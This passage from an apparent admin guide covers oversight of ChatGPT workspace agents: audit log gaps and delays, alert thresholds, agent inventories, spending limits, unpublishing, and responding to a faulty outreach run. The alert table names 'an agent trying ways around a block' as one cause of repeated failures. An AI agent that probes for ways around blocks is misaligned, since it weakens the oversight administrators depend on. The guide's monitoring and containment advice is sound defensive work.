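### Whether the log names the approver

OpenAI's April list of events does not include approval decisions. Elastic's September list has no field for the approval decision or the person who approved the action.

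It does have two related fields. One holds the approval policy for each app connected to the agent, so a security team can search for agents set to "Never ask". The other records whether a request to an app needed "elicitation", which means pausing to get something from the user. That probably includes approval, but it could also include other questions.

If an email is marked in the log as needing elicitation and the request later succeeded, someone presumably approved it. In ChatGPT, that was normally the person who started the run, whose name is in the log. In Slack, the same entry could mean that any of a dozen people approved it. A company that must prove who authorised a price offer should have that person send the email from the drafts folder, using their own account.

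An admin can check whether the log records who approved an agent's action by approving one test email, refusing another and comparing the entries. If the entries differ only in their final status, the log records what happened but not who allowed it.

### How late the logs arrive

OpenAI delivers the logs as files that each cover about ten minutes. It says 99 per cent of events reach a file within 30 minutes. The customer's monitoring software then has to download the file.

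Suppose a fault makes the outreach agent change 20 records a minute without approval. It could make 600 changes in the 30 minutes before the first one appears in the log, enough to alter every open lead. If the software checks for new files every five minutes and an admin takes 15 minutes to respond, the total could reach 1,000 changes, some to the same records.

| Speed of the agent | Changes in 30 minutes | Changes in 50 minutes |
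|---|---|---|
| Normal: 105 changes in an eight-hour day | About 7 | About 11 |
| Faulty: 20 changes a minute | 600 | 1,000 |

The delay hardly matters at the agent's normal speed, so the logs are a good way to find a slow, persistent error. To contain a fast one, the company needs a limit that works immediately. If the database can restrict the service account to 60 updates an hour, the agent can still make its usual 40 a day, and the fault can damage at most 60 records in the first hour. Alerts from the database or email service may also arrive sooner than OpenAI's logs.

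OpenAI guarantees that each event arrives at least once, so some may arrive twice. Every event has an ID, and the monitoring software should use it to discard duplicates before counting. Otherwise 20 emails could be counted as 40 and set off a false alarm.

### Alerts worth setting

The thresholds below suit the outreach agent's normal daily volumes. A company should set its own after watching an agent for a couple of weeks.

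| Alert when | Possible cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A new version lets an app act without approval | Someone chose "Never ask" | Whether the app can send, share or delete anything |
| The agent makes more than 60 updates or sends more than 30 emails in an hour | A faulty lead list or a repeating task | The latest records and the sent folder |
| Five runs or app requests fail in an hour | An expired login, or an agent trying ways around a block | The failure messages |
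| A new version adds an action or changes an app login | The agent has more access than the reviewer approved | Who published the version |
| Someone adds a schedule or an API trigger | The agent will run with nobody present | Which account those runs use |
| Someone outside the sales team starts a run | The agent is open to too many people | The Share menu and the Slack channel's members |
| No log file arrives for an hour on a busy day | The download has stopped working | The Admin key and the monitoring software |

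The alert for approval changes may be the most valuable, because it can arrive before any harm is done. For example, an editor might publish a new version hours before the overnight run that would use it. The high-volume alert usually arrives after much of the damage is done, but stopping the agent then can still prevent the rest.

Each alert should go to someone who can act on it when it arrives, since a builder who is asleep at 2 a.m. can't stop the agent. If nobody is on call at night, the overnight copy of the agent should only be able to make changes that the company can reverse in the morning.

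### Finding unknown, ownerless and over-permitted agents

Alerts cover the agents a security team knows about. An inventory finds the others, such as an agent that a salesperson built for a trade fair and shared by link. Once a month, an admin can work through these steps:

1. List every agent, from the admin console or, on Enterprise and Edu, through the Compliance API. Compare the list with last month's and with the record of reviewed agents. Ask the builder of any unfamiliar agent what it is for.
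2. Compare the agents' owners with the staff directory to find agents whose owner has left or changed jobs.
3. Compare the actions each agent may take with those it has taken in the last 30 days. Ask the builder to turn off any that it hasn't used, unless there is a known reason to keep them.
4. Look for apps set to "Never ask", shared logins that belong to an employee, and schedules nobody recognises.
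5. Ask the owners of agents with no recent runs whether they still need them. An unused agent may still have a working login.

The third step needs the Compliance Platform. According to Elastic, the configuration lists the allowed actions for each app, and the log records each action the agent requests. If the outreach agent is allowed to search, read, update and delete leads but has used only the first three actions in a month, the builder can turn off deletion without affecting its work. A quarterly job may not appear in 30 days of logs, so the admin should ask before removing anything.

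An admin may have trouble recovering an agent that has no owner. OpenAI says that editors can't transfer ownership, and it doesn't describe a way for admins to do it. A colleague who can open the agent and has permission to build can duplicate it, connect new logins and test the copy. The admin can then retire the original.

Other products make this easier. Notion's *Manage Custom Agents with the Admin API* says admins can transfer ownership of agents, turn off unused ones and apply the same limits to many at once.

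OpenAI's Admin plugin, which automates admin work, covers only part of the inventory. *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex* (OpenAI, 2026) describes recurring checks of members' permissions, access and credit usage. An admin could use the plugin to list everyone who can publish agents, but the announcement does not mention reviewing the agents themselves.

### Spending limits

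A sudden rise in spending can reveal an agent that is running too often. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had no budget caps or alerts for individual agents. On 18 June, it added credit analytics that rank agents, so admins can see which cost the most.

A cap for an individual agent still did not appear in OpenAI's documentation in November. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes limits at other levels:

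| Control | What it does | What it doesn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly user limit | Blocks a person's further use of features that count towards it | A task in progress may finish slightly over the limit |
| Workspace overage limit | Controls extra spending after the organisation has used its shared credits | It has no cap until a workspace owner sets one |
| Monthly budget, for contracts billed in dollars | Can pause affected features across the workspace | It is separate from each person's limit |
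| Usage alert | Notifies chosen people at a spending threshold | It does not stop anything |

An admin can set a default user limit for the workspace, a different limit for a group, and an exception for one person. The exception takes priority. Without one, someone in several groups gets the highest of those groups' limits. The "No limit" option is confusing because it gives members the workspace default when set for a group, but allows uncapped extra spending when set for overage.

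OpenAI does not specify whose limit applies when an agent runs on a schedule or in Slack. If scheduled runs count toward the limit of the person who created the schedule, that limit could serve as a rough cap on the agent. An admin can find out by scheduling one test run and checking a day later whose usage has gone up.

OpenAI says Business workspaces also have monthly credit limits and usage alerts. Spending limits are a poor safety control on any plan. Sending 600 short emails may use fewer credits than writing one long research report but could do far more harm.

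### Suspend, unpublish and delete

OpenAI told customers at launch that admins could "suspend" agents, but did not explain what that would do. A week later, its security overview said admins could "unpublish" or "delete" agents in the admin console or through the Compliance Platform, and did not mention suspending them. OpenAI may have used "suspend" to mean "unpublish".

| Term | What OpenAI says | What remains unclear |
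|---|---|---|
| Suspend | Admins can do it "if needed" | Whether it is a separate function |
| Unpublish | Admins can do it in the console or through an API | Whether it stops current runs, schedules, Slack and people with a link |
| Delete | It permanently removes the agent and nobody can undo it | Whether it stops a run that has already begun |

Unpublishing presumably removes an agent from the directory but keeps its instructions and version history. It probably also blocks new runs through the API, because OpenAI describes the API as a way to trigger published agents. It may not block runs started by a schedule or from a Slack channel.

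Deleting an agent is a bad first response to a problem. It can destroy the configuration that investigators need and an earlier version that the company wants to restore. It also doesn't recall emails the agent has already sent, and outside services may still accept the agent's login. An admin should delete an agent only after saving its records and deciding that nobody will use it again.

An admin can test in advance whether unpublishing an agent stops it mid-run. The admin gives a test agent 100 dummy records to update one at a time, unpublishes it after about 20, and watches the database. If the updates continue, unpublishing doesn't stop current runs. The admin can then try to start the unpublished agent from a direct link, a schedule, Slack and the API, and record which of them work. Repeating the first test, but disabling the service account instead of unpublishing the agent, shows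 how quickly that stops it.

### Responding to a bad run

Suppose an editor publishes a new version of the outreach agent with the scoring instructions accidentally reversed. At 9:00, a salesperson asks it to rescore all 600 open leads, and it changes 20 records a minute. Another salesperson notices at 9:15 that the best leads have the lowest scores. By then the agent has changed 300 records, and the first of those changes may not reach the log until 9:30.

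The response should follow this order, although different people can do the first two steps at the same time:

1. **Stop the agent.** An admin unpublishes it. The owner removes its schedules and Slack channel, and someone revokes any token that a program uses to start it. If anyone can still open the agent, the owner makes it private and removes individual and group access.
2. **Revoke its connection in the outside service.** The database administrator disables the service account or withdraws ChatGPT's access to it. If this happens at 9:22, the agent has changed 440 records instead of 600. The email administrator does the same for the sales mailbox.
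3. **Preserve the evidence.** Someone saves the agent's configuration, version history and memory files, and exports the database history and sent emails. On Enterprise and Edu, they also download the logs, then download them again an hour later and the next day to catch late events.
4. **Repair the data.** The database administrator lists every change by the service account since 9:00 and restores the old values. Salespeople contact anyone who received a wrong email.
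5. **Restore an earlier version.** The owner republishes the last version that worked, tests it on dummy records and reconnects its accounts.

The second step matters most if the run is still going, because it works even if unpublishing the agent doesn't stop the run. This step is simplest when the agent has its own service account. If the agent acts through employees' accounts, the quickest way to stop all of them may be for a ChatGPT admin to turn off the action or the whole app. That may also interrupt other agents and ordinary conversations, but it is usually better than letting hundreds of wrong emails go out. Some services continue to accept an existing login for a while after an administrator revokes it, so someone should watch for further changes.

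The company has to save the logs before OpenAI's 30-day limit runs out. OpenAI (2025) published example scripts for downloading them, which the company can test in advance. A saved copy of the agent's configuration is also important, because the Compliance API's current view may change as soon as someone edits the agent.

It is safer to reverse only the service account's changes, skipping records that a person has edited since, than to restore the whole database to its state at 9:00. A full restore would erase everyone else's work since then, including any scores a salesperson corrected by hand at 9:20. The administrator should also check whether the agent's changes triggered any automatic emails. If the agent disclosed personal data, the company's privacy officer should hear about it the same day, because the law may set a short deadline for reporting it.

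Republishing an earlier version may not undo everything. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also restores approval settings and logins, and a false fact could remain in the agent's memory. The editors' shared draft may still contain the instructions the owner meant to undo, and the next person to publish could put them back into effect. The owner should check all of these before reconnecting the database, then set the agent to "Always ask" for its first day back in use.
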